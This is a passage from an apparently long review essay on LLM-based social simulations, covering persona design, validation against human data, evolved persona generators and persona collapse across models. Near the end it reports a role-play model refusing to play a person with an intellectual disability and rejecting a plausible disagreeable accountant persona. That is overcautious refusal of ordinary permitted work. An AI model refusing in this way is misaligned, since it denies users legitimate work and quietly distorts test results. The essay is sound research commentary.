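Party loyalty influences real people's choices, so agents should behave differently when their personas no longer mention it, and the removals alone don't prove that the full personas were wrong. The evidence of exaggeration comes from the comparisons with real people, which have weaknesses. One Twitter benchmark covers legislators, who are not ordinary users. The other covers people who followed politicians during the 2012 election, of whom 33% of liberals and 20% of conservatives followed the other side. With all three layers removed, 46.0% of Democratic and 22.4% of Republican agents said in the questionnaire that they would follow an opponent, so the Republican figure is close and the Democratic one is too high. No version of the personas matched all the benchmarks.

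Still, the removals make it much harder to draw conclusions about platforms from the original study. Let $Y(k,d)$ be the share of cross-party follows on platform $k$ with persona version $d$, and let $k=0$ be the base platform. Larooij and Törnberg measured

$$Y(k,d)-Y(0,d)$$

for six changes $k$, always with the full personas. To conclude that a platform change does little, one would need this difference to stay small for every reasonable $d$. An agent that refuses to follow any opponent will go on refusing however many of their posts it sees, so a feed that favours the other party can't achieve much. Real people might respond to the same feed. Larooij and Törnberg call their measured effects upper bounds because the changes were so drastic, but that is true only if the agents respond to a change at least as readily as people would. As far as party division is concerned, the simulation may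 therefore show how models act out labels, and reveal little about how platforms affect people.

The finding on unequal attention probably depends less on persona details. Popular posts become more visible and so gain more reposts, whatever the party of the people reposting them. However, the persona removals didn't test this.

Changing a persona's format can affect a simulation even when its content stays the same, but the size of the effect depends on the model. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 agents with fixed opinions and wrote their personas either as bullet points or as prose. It measured assortativity, a correlation that is high when agents interact mostly with those who share their views. With GPT-5.2, switching the format changed assortativity by 0.194, compared with 0.068 for changing how often agents were active and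 0.001 for changing the number of recommended posts. With Claude Haiku 4.5, switching the format changed it by only 0.002, while changing the activity level changed it by 0.103.

### Simulations as a source of possible mechanisms

Larooij and Törnberg could reply that they never meant to reproduce a real platform. They built a minimal model, which leaves out most of reality to show how a few simple processes could produce a familiar pattern. They present their findings as "a starting-point for further inquiry". Even if all its numbers are wrong, the model can be useful because it suggests a plausible mechanism, the loop between reposting and following, that others can now look for in real data.

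The defence works for the claim that such a loop *could* divide a network, but less well when the personas already contain much of the division. In a traditional simulation, the researcher sets how strongly agents prefer their own kind as a number that readers can see. Here the sentence "You hate Donald Trump" can create a similar preference, but nobody knows how strong it is until they run the simulation without that sentence.

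Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, argue that stronger claims require more checking. Even a study that only suggests a hypothesis should show that its result doesn't depend on a single prompt, model or random seed. A claim about why something happens also requires varying the personas, memory and interaction rules, and advice on what a platform should do requires the most checking. Larooij and Törnberg repeated their runs and tried three models, which is reasonable support for a hypothesis. Their suggestion that reform may require rethinking platform architecture is closer to an explanation or a recommendation.

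### Checking a simulation against real platforms

Validation means checking whether a model is accurate enough for its purpose. Larooij and Törnberg's earlier review of 35 such simulations, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), lists five ways to do it: asking people to judge the output, looking for well-known social patterns, comparing the model with other models, comparing it with human data, and testing its internal consistency. Their own platform study relies mostly on well-known patterns. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because many mechanisms can divide a network by party.

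According to *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), validation has to cover the agents, the mechanisms and the overall outcomes. To check the agents on the Amsterdam platform, researchers would need survey answers and social media records from the same people, with their consent, so that they could compare each agent with the person it simulates. To check the mechanism, they would need to know how often real users follow someone after reposting them, and how much less often when that person supports the other party. The outcomes to compare would include cross-party follows among ordinary users, the distribution of attention and, above all, the effect of changing the feed.

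Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, attempted the last of these comparisons. Their 13,835 agents had simple personas (a name, age, gender and education) and browsed feeds of 40 real Twitter posts. Some agents saw two or four extra news posts. For comparison, the researchers used a field experiment in which a changed recommendation algorithm had shown people more news on YouTube. They divided the increase in news as a share of engagement by the increase in news as a share of the feed:

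| | Increase in feed (points) | Increase in engagement (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on YouTube | 11.99 | 16.29 | 1.36 |
| Agents, two extra posts | 4.93 | 6.55 | 1.33 |
| Agents, four extra posts | 9.86 | 10.98 | 1.11 |

An agent that clicked on posts at random would score about 1, because its engagement would follow the contents of the feed. The result for four extra posts is closer to that score than to the human result, even though the ratios look close. The studies also measured different behaviour, since the YouTube users watched videos while the agents liked, shared and commented on posts or followed their authors.

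No human experiment supports the simulation's largest effect. Moving two news posts to the top of the feed produced about seven times as much engagement with news as placing them at random. Li and colleagues warn that this may be partly an artefact, because a language model processes the whole feed as one long text and can give too much weight to the beginning. In the unmodified feed, 70% of engagement went to the first three of the 40 posts.

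They also dropped the agents that never did anything, about 1,165 of the original 15,000. People who only read are common on real platforms, and a feed change might affect them differently.

Li and colleagues suggest that recording the simulation's predictions before running the experiment on people would be a stronger test. This order matters for language models in particular, because a model's training data may include an older experiment, and the model could then reproduce the result without simulating anyone well. For the Amsterdam platform, researchers could record the predicted effect of each feed change under several versions of the personas, then check which version, if any, predicts real users' behavior.

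## Persona Generators: searching for code that produces a wide range of people

SimReddit extended the designer's list of people, and the Amsterdam platform took its members from a survey. Both methods need someone who knows roughly who the people will be. Nobody knows this when a company tests a new kind of product, or when a researcher asks how people might react to a future event. For such cases, Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched for a program that can write a set of personas for any situation, covering as many as possible of the opinions people might hold. They call such a program a Persona Generator.

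The paper's argument for coverage is strongest for hypothetical situations. Nobody can match the distribution of real reactions to an invention that doesn't exist, but a tester can still try to include every possible reaction.

### From one sentence to ten statements

One of their contexts is set in 2035, when artificial general intelligence (AGI) is automating nearly all office work, from law to middle management. The researchers give a short description to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, which expands it, proposes two or three axes on which people might differ, and writes statements to measure each axis. For AGI it proposed two axes, the threat people see and the opportunity they see, with five statements for each. One threat statement is that AGI feels like a direct threat to the person's own future, and one opportunity statement is that AGI brings relief from tedious work.

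Paglieri and colleagues gave the model four published questionnaires to imitate, including the Big Five Inventory and a scale for depression, anxiety and stress. They used 30 of the 50 resulting questionnaires for training, 10 for validation and 10 for a final test. The contexts include sleep quality in 2025, the morale of the Greek army at Troy, Viking warriors in Valhalla and the Salem witch trials.

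### Two stages and an interview

The generator then works in two stages. Stage 1 decides where each persona stands on the axes, and stage 2 expands each position into a full description. Stage 2 handles each persona separately, so it can write them all in parallel. The differences between personas must therefore come mainly from stage 1.

One persona for the AGI context is Elias, a former union electrician who lost his job to automation five years ago. He stands at 0.91 on threat and 0.23 on opportunity. In his first-person description, he meets every new situation by asking what people are losing and who profits, and he looks for a protest to join or a petition to sign.

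The interview runs in Concordia, a software library for simulations with language models. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, plays Elias. Before answering each statement, it works out what kind of situation this is, what kind of person Elias is, and what such a person would do. The program erases his memory after every answer so one answer can't influence the next.

As with the Japanese villagers, the program averages each persona's answers on each axis. If Elias scores 4.8 on threat and 1.2 on opportunity, his point is (4.8, 1.2) in a square that runs from 1 to 5 on each side. A set of 25 personas gives 25 points, and the researchers can measure how well the points fill the square.

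### Six measures of spread

Paglieri and colleagues use six measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of the space that lies within a certain distance of at least one persona. The program estimates it by scattering 10,000 random points and counting those that are close enough to a persona.
- **Convex hull volume** is the size of the smallest shape without dents that contains all the personas. With two axes, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the outermost points.
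- **Average pairwise distance** is the mean distance between two personas.
- **Minimum pairwise distance** is the distance between the two most similar personas, which is near zero if the set contains duplicates.
- **Dispersion** is the radius of the largest empty circle, or empty ball if there are three axes. Lower is better.
- **KL divergence** compares the set with an ideal one that fills the space evenly. Lower is better here too.

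Any one of these can be misleading on its own. Suppose one generator puts 25 personas in the corners of the AGI square, with seven in one corner and six in each of the others, and a second generator spaces 25 personas evenly in a five-by-five grid.

| Measure | Four corners | Even grid |
|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise distance | 3.55 | 2.65 |
| Convex hull area | 16 | 16 |
| Minimum pairwise distance | 0 | 1 |
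| Radius of the largest empty circle | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| Coverage within a distance of 1 | 20% | 100% |
| KL divergence from an even spread over 25 boxes | 1.83 | 0 |

The corner set does better on average distance and equally well on hull area, but it contains only four kinds of people, all with extreme views. It has nobody who is fairly worried and a little hopeful, and the other four measures detect this gap.

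Coverage also depends on the distance that counts as "close enough". The researchers set this distance by generating evenly spread sets with the same number of points and finding the radius at which such a set covers 99% of the space. A coverage of 0.82 therefore means that the personas cover 82% of the space at a radius where an evenly spread set would cover 99%. With few personas and three axes, this radius has to be large. If 27 personas are arranged in a regular three-by-three-by-three grid, the farthest point is about 1.15 from the nearest persona, more than one step on the answer scale. A user can thus count as covered even if the nearest persona differs noticeably from her.

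Filling the whole space may not be desirable. To reach the top of both AGI axes, a persona would have to strongly disagree that society will adapt "smoothly and equitably for all its members" and strongly agree that AGI makes the future brighter and more prosperous for everyone. Few people could hold both views without contradicting themselves, but the measures reward a persona in that corner as much as one anywhere else.

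### Rewriting the generator 500 times

The search for a good generator uses AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites a program, a second program scores the result, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. In symbols, the search looks for the code $\phi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(c,D,I)}\left[M\big(\Psi(G_\phi(c,D,N),\,I)\big)\right].$$

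The innermost function is the generator $G_\phi$, which creates $N$ personas from a context $c$ and axes $D$. The interview $\Psi$ then collects each persona's answers to the statements $I$ and converts them into points. $M$ measures the spread of these points, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages that measure over questionnaires.

Paglieri and colleagues began with three generators. The first wrote formative memories for each persona, the second placed personas in small batches, and the third used ordinary code to choose the positions on the axes with quasi-random numbers, which fill a space more evenly than random ones. At each of 500 iterations, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the code, some of the personas it had produced, their scores, and an instruction for changing the code. Some instructions were specific, such as replacing memories with a list of five dos and don'ts, and others were just requests for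 a "crazy idea".

The search ran as ten separate populations of programs, called islands, so that one early success could not take over the whole search. Each island kept its best program on each of the six measures. Roughly every 100 iterations, the system replaced the programs on the weakest islands with copies from the strongest.

After the first of these extinctions, every surviving program descended from the generator with quasi-random positions. A sampling formula avoids the mode collapse that occurs when a language model chooses the people itself. The model then just puts the positions into words. But the researchers had already written this idea into one of their starting programs, so the search only selected it. In stage 2, programs that wrote childhood memories soon died out, and the winners described how a persona reasons and acts. The best program overall wrote first-person paragraphs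 like the one for Elias, and the best on hull volume wrote if-then rules.

### Results on new contexts

The evolved generator reached a coverage of 0.82 on the 10 test questionnaires. The researchers compared it with a prompt that asks for diverse personas, Concordia's own generator (which invents formative memories), and Nemotron Personas (a dataset of 100,000 personas based on US population statistics). They also repeated the test with 100 personas per context.

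| Source of personas | Coverage, 25 personas | Coverage, 100 personas | Hull volume, 100 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Nemotron Personas | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Diversity prompt | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Concordia generator | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

The diversity prompt is the most useful comparison because it is what a tester would otherwise use. Nemotron's personas are modern Americans drawn at random, even when the questions concern Valhalla or Mongolian nomads, so they were not designed to cover a wide range on these axes.

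All coverage scores fall with 100 personas because the radius shrinks. Paglieri and colleagues write that the order of the methods stayed the same, but Nemotron dropped from second place to fourth. A smaller radius lowers the scores of clustered sets most, which may explain the drop. The evolved generator's coverage lead over the diversity prompt also narrowed, from 17 points to 7, and the prompt had the better KL divergence, at 20.7 compared with 26.8. The generator kept a large lead on hull volume and average distance, so its main advantage in the larger sets is that it reaches the extremes. None of these figures has an error bar, because repeating the runs with other random seeds would have cost too much.

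The test contexts were new to the search, but Gemini wrote both their questionnaires and the training ones in the same style. The results therefore show that the generator can spread personas across whatever axes Gemini proposes, but not that it would do as well on a questionnaire written by, say, a pharmacist who knows which customers get into trouble.

### Comparison with human answers

A search that rewards extremes could produce personas of people who couldn't exist. Paglieri and colleagues had judges rate how realistic the personas were, which can catch a description that contradicts itself. But a judge can't tell from a fluent paragraph whether anyone like Elias exists, and SimReddit's guessing test showed how easily generated text passes for real.

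More informatively, the researchers compared the personas' answers to a Big Five questionnaire with those of 1,000 real people. Of the personas, 98% had a combination of the five traits that fell within the human range, but together they covered only 62.9% of that range. The gap remained even though these traits are among the most studied in psychology and the model must have been trained on a great deal of text about them.

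Five axes are much harder to cover than two or three. Even if each axis can only be high or low, there are $2^5=32$ combinations, more than a set of 25 personas can include.

The KL divergence between the personas and the people was 0.99. This mismatch is no defect in a set designed for coverage.

### From stated opinions to behaviour

A questionnaire records what a persona says about itself, so Paglieri and colleagues also ran two tests of what the personas do. In the first, each persona told a joke to friends. The baseline personas kept joking about skeletons, atoms, a snail in a car dealership and someone named Old Man Hemlock. The evolved personas told more varied jokes, including dry and dark ones. One compared debating whether to call the economy a recession to arguing over the brand of life raft on the Titanic.

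In the second test, two drivers met after a car crash. The baseline personas were overly polite even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car. Among the evolved personas, Alex Finch and Ricardo Alvarez argued until Finch demanded a police report and Alvarez mocked his stamp collection. Luna Vargas and Beatrix Finch moved their cars out of the way and agreed to exchange insurance details, and Beatrix offered a bottle of water and a biscuit. Someone testing a chatbot for insurance claims wants this variety because the chatbot should be ready for both kinds of driver. Two of these four drivers are called Finch, a small sign that the model repeats itself wherever no axis controls the details.

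The evolved generators beat the baselines on both tasks when the researchers compared embeddings of the texts along the axes. But these results were noisy and did not improve as steadily as the generators' questionnaire scores. Paglieri and colleagues offer two explanations: variety in free text is hard to measure, and variety in stated preferences may not correlate strongly with variety in behaviour.

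The personas give a reason to suspect the second explanation. Elias's description includes the sentence "My AGI Threat Appraisal is sky-high at 0.91". Alfie Bell, a civil servant persona for another context, has a trust in institutions of 0.977 and a perception of inequality of 0.057. A model given such a number hardly needs to imagine a person to respond to a statement about the same axis, because it can convert 0.91 into "strongly agree". One of the instructions for rewriting the code called for opinions related to the axes "to ensure they are measurable by questionnaire". The search could exploit this shortcut from numbers to answers because only questionnaire answers counted towards the score.

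Other studies have found a gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) prompted 12 models to be agreeable. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable (a regression coefficient of 3.95). Agreeable people tend to give in to others' opinions, so the researchers also tested whether the models changed their answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed. The persona had almost no effect on this (0.03, indistinguishable from zero).

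Questionnaires may make models look more consistent than they are because it is so clear what the questions measure. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that models can recognise which trait a standard item measures from its wording, while everyday requests contain far fewer such clues. But recognition can't be the whole explanation. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned the questionnaire statements themselves into concrete scenarios for 25 models, and the models' self-descriptions still predicted their behaviour poorly.

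Broad traits are weak predictors in people too. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that the correlation between a human trait and a specific act rarely exceeds 0.20. They therefore also asked 11 models about their intentions for a particular task, such as how carefully they meant to turn over cards in a gambling game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, these answers predicted behaviour about as well as they do in humans, with an average correlation of 0.40 over three tasks, while Big Five answers did not predict it. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the answers about intentions no longer predicted whether a model would give in to a user's opinion. Giving the model a persona made its answers more consistent between conversations, but its behaviour still didn't match them.

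Much of this evidence concerns models' default character or short trait descriptions, and a detailed persona may work better. Models in the MatrAIx trials mostly followed their assigned behaviour, so the safest approach is probably to write the behaviour that matters into the persona. For example, "You never bring up your medicines unless someone asks" specifies how the model should act in a chat with a pharmacy. If the persona only says that Doreen's openness about her health is 0.08, the model would give the right questionnaire answers but might still mention warfarin in its first message. A set of personas can therefore be spread evenly over the questionnaire and still show persona collapse, in which supposedly different personas cluster into a few patterns of behaviour.

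### Resampling a covering set to match a population

The resampling that Paglieri and colleagues have in mind resembles what survey researchers do when they interview extra members of a small group and then give each of them less weight. Each persona with scores $x$ gets the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{\text{share of real people near }x}{\text{share of personas near }x}.$$

Suppose 100 personas fall into four groups of 25, and the groups make up 70%, 20%, 9% and 1% of the real population. Each persona in these groups gets a weight of 2.8, 0.8, 0.36 or 0.04, respectively. The weighted set matches the population's proportions but still contains 25 members of the rarest group, whereas a proportional sample of 100 would contain about one.

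The price is less precision for the population as a whole. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted personas that would be as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}\approx 46.$$

For estimating an overall average, the 100 personas are about as useful as 46 would be. This is often a reasonable tradeoff if the tester knows the four shares.

Resampling requires knowing how common each kind of person is, and nobody knows this for many of the contexts in the paper. For example, there are no data on how people will react to AGI in 2035, and the paper gives this lack of data as one reason for preferring coverage. Resampling is therefore unavailable in the cases where the argument for coverage is strongest. Even for existing populations, the tester needs to know how common each combination of traits is. If we know that 30% of people distrust doctors and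 2% take blood thinners, we still don't know how many do both.

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, resampled personas on a large scale. They built more than 160,000 personas from blogs, tweets and Reddit posts, had language models answer a Big Five questionnaire as each persona, and compared the answers with those of one million people from 223 countries and regions. They kept the 70% of personas with the highest weights, then decided how often to draw each remaining persona using optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

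Averaged over three models and four measures of mismatch, the error on the Big Five was 0.186, which is 29% lower than the 0.263 for a random selection of the same size, though a considerable mismatch remained. On three questionnaires not used in the resampling, the error fell by only 5%, from 0.239 to 0.226. Matching people on one set of traits did little to improve the match on others, so a tester who weights personas by their attitudes to AGI can't assume that their savings, family ties or health will also be representative.

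Resampling also can't repair the individual personas. In the resampled set, the correlations between Big Five traits, which can range from −1 to 1, differed from those in people by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.44 in the random selection. Nemotron's differed by 0.80, although its personas are based on real population statistics. The human answers came from all over the world and Nemotron describes Americans, which may explain part of the difference, but correct ages and occupations evidently don't ensure realistic personalities.

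The first step of this procedure, keeping the top 70% by weight, would harm a covering set because the rarest people have the lowest weights and would be discarded first. In the example with four groups, all 25 members of the 1% group would be lost, along with five from the 9% group. Hu and colleagues had a different goal, and their pool was missing some rare people even before resampling, because they had removed posts that a model labelled harmful and users with fewer than six posts. A tester who wants to find failures and also estimate how common they are should keep the full covering set for finding them and apply weights only for the estimate.

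Weighting also works only if each persona behaves like the people it represents. Each member of the largest group carries 70 times the weight of someone in the rarest group, so if the model plays the largest group too politely, the weighted estimate mostly measures the model's politeness. This could happen even if every questionnaire answer were correct.

### Axes that nobody listed

Coverage is relative to the axes, and here a language model chose them. Suppose Gemini proposes trust in doctors, worry about health and comfort with technology as the axes for the pharmacy chatbot. A generator could fill this space fully without including anyone like Doreen. Some personas would distrust doctors, but none would have to take a blood thinner or keep quiet about it. If one in 1,000 generated personas had this combination, a set of 25 would very probably miss it, even with 100% coverage.

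*What Persona Are We Missing?* (Su, Zhou et al., 2026) tested how well models find such unlisted traits. It used 200 questions from the scripts of *Friends*, *Frasier* and *The Office* in which one character asks another to make a choice, such as "Would you form a band with me?". The model received the preceding conversation, the second character's age and gender, and the two characters' basic relationship. It then had to name the unknown facts about the second character that would most affect the answer, such as whether she is adventurous or needs money.

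Human annotators had named about four such facts per question. With an ordinary prompt, the best model, Qwen3-32B, found 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 found 41%. A lower score doesn't always mean a worse suggestion, because the annotators disagreed and there may be no complete list of facts to find. Only 59% of one annotator's facts matched those of the others, and an outsider who read just the instructions reached 50%.

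Models and people tended to miss different things. All five models named goals more often than people did. Relationships made up 24% of the facts named by people, but only 5% of those named by GPT-4.1 and 14% of those named by Qwen3-32B. Relationships matter in the pharmacy example because the user may be asking for someone else. A man who wants a painkiller for his mother might not know that she takes warfarin. He could have average scores on trust, worry and comfort with technology, and a questionnaire about his own attitudes would not distinguish him from a man who wants a painkiller for his own sore knee.

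GPT-4.1's suggestions scored slightly higher than the human ones for their influence on the choice (1.69 compared with 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 2). However, GPT-4.1 was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own way of explaining people. Sitcom characters are also easier to understand than real users, and they rarely make decisions such as choosing a medicine. The study therefore shows that models overlook relevant traits in familiar social situations, but not how many they would overlook in a pharmacy.

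Another approach is to look for axes in a model's outputs. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) did this for writing style by generating many answers to one prompt and finding the main directions in which the model's internal activations varied. For the strongest model, the top two directions corresponded to 44% of the stylistic dimensions that people had asked for. A method like this can only find differences that already appear in the model's answers, so if every simulated customer mentions her medicines, it won't find an axis for not mentioning them.

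Su and colleagues suggest having one model propose influential traits, another add the relationships that the first tends to leave out, and a person remove the irrelevant ones. For a Persona Generator, this would mean having people review the axes before the program writes any personas. A pharmacist could add "takes a medicine that interacts with common painkillers" and "doesn't mention it" in a minute. But each added axis multiplies the number of combinations, and 25 personas would soon be too few to cover them. The reviewer would then have to decide which combinations are dangerous enough to add by hand.

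## When 1,144 personas behave like a few types

A model may play many different personas alike, so writing a wide range of them doesn't guarantee a wide range of behaviour. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this persona collapse in eight models.

They combined 26 attributes at random, including age, country, occupation, hobbies, criminal record and a low, neutral or high level of each Big Five trait. They discarded 856 of the 2,000 combinations as incomplete or impossible, such as a five-year-old accountant, but kept unusual people who could exist, such as a neurotic, disagreeable accountant. Each model then played the remaining 1,144 personas in three tasks: the 44-item Big Five Inventory, 131 moral dilemmas and a written self-introduction. For the personality test, the researchers also had answers from 2,058 people in the United States.

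A persona's 44 answers define a point in a 44-dimensional space. The real people's points form an irregular cloud in the same space, and three measures show how closely the personas' cloud resembles it.

### Coverage, clumping and complexity

The coverage measure starts from the real people. Draw a ball around each person, just large enough to reach that person's $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other people. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one persona:

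$$\text{Cov}=\frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{j=1}^{N_h}\mathbf{1}\left[\operatorname{dist}(x_j,X_g)\le r_k(x_j)\right].$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of people, $x_j$ is one person's point, $r_k(x_j)$ is the radius of that person's ball, and $\operatorname{dist}(x_j,X_g)$ is the distance to the nearest persona.

This measure is not very sensitive to rare people. If one person in 1,000 has some unusual combination of answers, about two of the 2,058 balls belong to such people, and missing both lowers the score by only 0.1 percentage points. The balls are also larger where people are sparse. Suppose four people score 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 5.0 on a scale, and $k=1$. The first three have balls with a radius of 0.2, while the person at 5.0 has one with a radius of 3.6. A persona at 2.0 lies only inside that largest ball, so the person at 5.0 counts as covered even though the persona is three points away.

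A set can also reach many neighbourhoods and still consist mostly of dense clumps. The Hopkins statistic detects this by comparing two kinds of distance. Pick $m$ personas at random and let $a_t$ be the distance from each to the nearest other persona. Then pick $m$ random locations in the same region and let $b_t$ be the distance from each to the nearest persona. The statistic is

$$H=\frac{\sum_t b_t}{\sum_t b_t+\sum_t a_t}.$$

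Randomly scattered personas give a value near 0.5. When personas are clumped, they are close to each other but far from most random locations, so $H$ approaches 1. If 25 personas are all at the four corners of a square, each has an exact duplicate and $H=1$. If they form an even five-by-five grid, $H$ is about 0.28, because each persona is a full step from its neighbours while a random location is on average 0.38 steps from the nearest persona.

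The third measure, local intrinsic dimension, is the number of independent ways in which nearby points differ. A long string winding through a crowded room passes close to almost everyone, but a point on the string can only move forwards or backwards. In an illustration by Xiao and colleagues, a single line through a cloud of people reaches a coverage of 0.89.

The number of points within a distance $r$ grows roughly as $r^d$, where $d$ is the dimension. Doubling $r$ doubles the number on a string and quadruples it on a flat sheet. In many dimensions, most of a point's neighbours therefore lie near the edge of any ball around it. The estimate uses the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ to a point's $k$ nearest neighbours:

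$$\hat d=\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_k}{r_\ell}\right)^{-1}.$$

An estimate of 14.4, the human value, means that the closer neighbours lie at a geometric mean of about 93% of the distance to the $k$-th neighbour. For an estimate of 5.1, the figure is about 82%.

### No model resembled the human sample

The last four models in the table have had extra training for role-play.

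| | Coverage | Hopkins statistic | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

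Qwen3-4B does well on coverage, but its personas form more clumps than people do, and their answers are only about half as complex as people's. One possible reason is that the prompt stated each persona's level on the five traits. If a model simply converts "low", "neutral" and "high" into standard answers, it can produce at most $3^5=243$ answer patterns, whatever the other 21 attributes are. Seven of the eight models had an intrinsic dimension between 4.6 and 7.3, which fits this explanation, though Xiao and colleagues did not test it.

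MiniMax-M2-Her has the opposite problem. Its answers are more complex than people's and hardly clump, but they reach only 6% of the human neighbourhoods. Random answers would look similar. Someone who ticks boxes at random may agree both that she is talkative and that she is quiet. Such answers add variety but resemble those of few real people. The model's self-introductions support the idea that its answers are partly random. Each persona wrote three, and 83% of the variation in their measured style came from differences between attempts by the same persona.

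The human sample came from one country, while the personas came from several, including India, Brazil and Nigeria. Xiao and colleagues think a worldwide sample would be even harder to cover. That is plausible, but some of the mismatch could be legitimate, since a persona from Nigeria need not answer like an American. When they gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the 2,058 human participants, its answers still formed separate clusters on a two-dimensional map, while the participants' answers were spread out. Such maps can exaggerate clusters, so this check is only suggestive.

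### The same answer from everyone

On 17 of the 131 moral dilemmas, Qwen3-4B gave the same rating for all 1,144 personas. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's moral ratings. The prompt may partly explain this, because it told each persona to judge as an impartial observer. Without human ratings for comparison, we don't know how much people with these backgrounds would have disagreed.

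How badly a model collapses depends on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B answered "neither agree nor disagree" to 84% of the personality items, but used the widest range of ratings on the moral dilemmas. A tester choosing a model to simulate pharmacy customers, for example, therefore has to look at how the personas differ in pharmacy conversations, not on a personality questionnaire.

In the self-introductions, the models usually stated a persona's gender (89%) and country (86%), but rarely age (30%) or social class (23%). These figures come from a keyword search, which misses hints such as a description of a neighbourhood. Still, Doreen's warfarin could easily go unmentioned too if it were one of 26 attributes.

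HER-32B sometimes refused to play a person with an intellectual disability, citing a policy against stereotyping vulnerable groups. It also rejected a neurotic, disagreeable accountant, partly because the profile listed no education, which is a fair objection, and partly because such a temperament might not suit a stable accounting career. Counting personas before running them can therefore overstate coverage, because the count includes personas the model refuses to play.

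*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) found a similar problem with everyday choices. When each persona chose independently from a few options, the choices collapsed onto one option in 85% of cases. This was worst when one answer was obviously sensible, but even a question about food preferences produced 96% agreement. The pattern also appeared in GLM-5.2, a newer model than those Xiao and colleagues tested. The alternative is to ask the model directly what share of the population would choose each option. Those shares may be useful for matching a population, but they can't replace personas in simulated conversations with a chatbot.

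### Adding more personas

Xiao and colleagues tested whether more personas would fill the gaps by drawing samples of 50 to 1,100. Coverage and complexity rose only slowly as the samples grew and stayed far below human levels, while clumping increased. They conclude that collapse is a property of the model and that even collections of a billion personas won't fix it. Their conclusion is an extrapolation from at most 1,100 personas, but the reasoning is sound if the extra personas are of the same kind and the same model plays them.

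Suppose again that one user in 1,000 is like Doreen, and that the model plays such a person convincingly only one time in ten. The chance of getting at least one convincing Doreen in $n$ random draws is

$$1-(1-0.001\times 0.1)^n.$$

The tester now needs about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance, instead of about 3,000. If the model always has her mention her medicines without being asked, no number of draws is enough.

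### Faithful personas and exaggerated differences

Choosing a model that follows its personas more closely also has a drawback, because such models can exaggerate the differences between personas. Xiao and colleagues measured fidelity as the rank correlation $\rho$ between a persona's assigned level on a trait and its score on that trait. They measured the gap between "high" and "low" personas with Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. All five models with a fidelity above 0.9 had a $d$ above 6, and Qwen3-32B reached 13.7. Psychologists usually find values of 0.1 to 0.5 between groups of people, and call a value of 2 "huge".

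The comparison with 2 makes the exaggeration look worse than it is. Those human figures mostly describe groups such as men and women, whose members vary widely on any trait, whereas the personas were grouped by the trait being measured. A fairer comparison is with people sorted into thirds by their scores on the trait. If those scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds differ by about 4.1. The five most faithful models produce differences 1.9 to 3.3 times as large.

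The models could follow the labels just as faithfully without such extremes, leaving more ordinary variation within each group. With three equally large groups, $\rho$ can't exceed about 0.94, which it reaches when the groups don't overlap. Qwen3-32B is at this ceiling, but people sorted into thirds would be there too, with their effect size of 4.1.

As a result, testers miss people whose behaviour only partly fits their description. The personas testing a budgeting app might include some who never miss a payment and some who miss every one, but not an organised person who forgets a single bill during a divorce. Low fidelity does not solve this, since MiniMax-M2-Her had the smallest effect size (1.1) and also the lowest coverage.

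### Training models to play personas

Two of the role-play models can be compared with the general model they started from. One is CoSER-Llama-8B, which is Llama 3.1 8B further trained on literary characters. This training cut coverage from 0.47 to 0.16 and fidelity from 0.92 to 0.80. Effect sizes also fell, mainly because the personas became more alike.

HER-32B is Qwen3-32B trained first on examples of role-play, then with reinforcement learning, which rewards better performances. To separate the effects of the two stages, Xiao and colleagues trained their own approximation of the intermediate model, CoSER-Qwen-32B. Coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56 after training on examples and to 0.38 after reinforcement learning, even though the last stage made the answers more complex. Using an approximation makes the size of each drop uncertain, but it doesn't affect the overall drop from Qwen3-32B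 to HER-32B.

Training for believable dialogue evidently doesn't produce a believable population. It's unclear how much of the collapse comes from training of any kind, because all eight models had already been post-trained and base models follow persona prompts too poorly for a clean comparison. The study also left out the leading closed models. Within the Qwen3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model had lower coverage and larger effect sizes than the 4-billion-parameter one, so size alone doesn't seem to help.

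### Comparison with evolved generators

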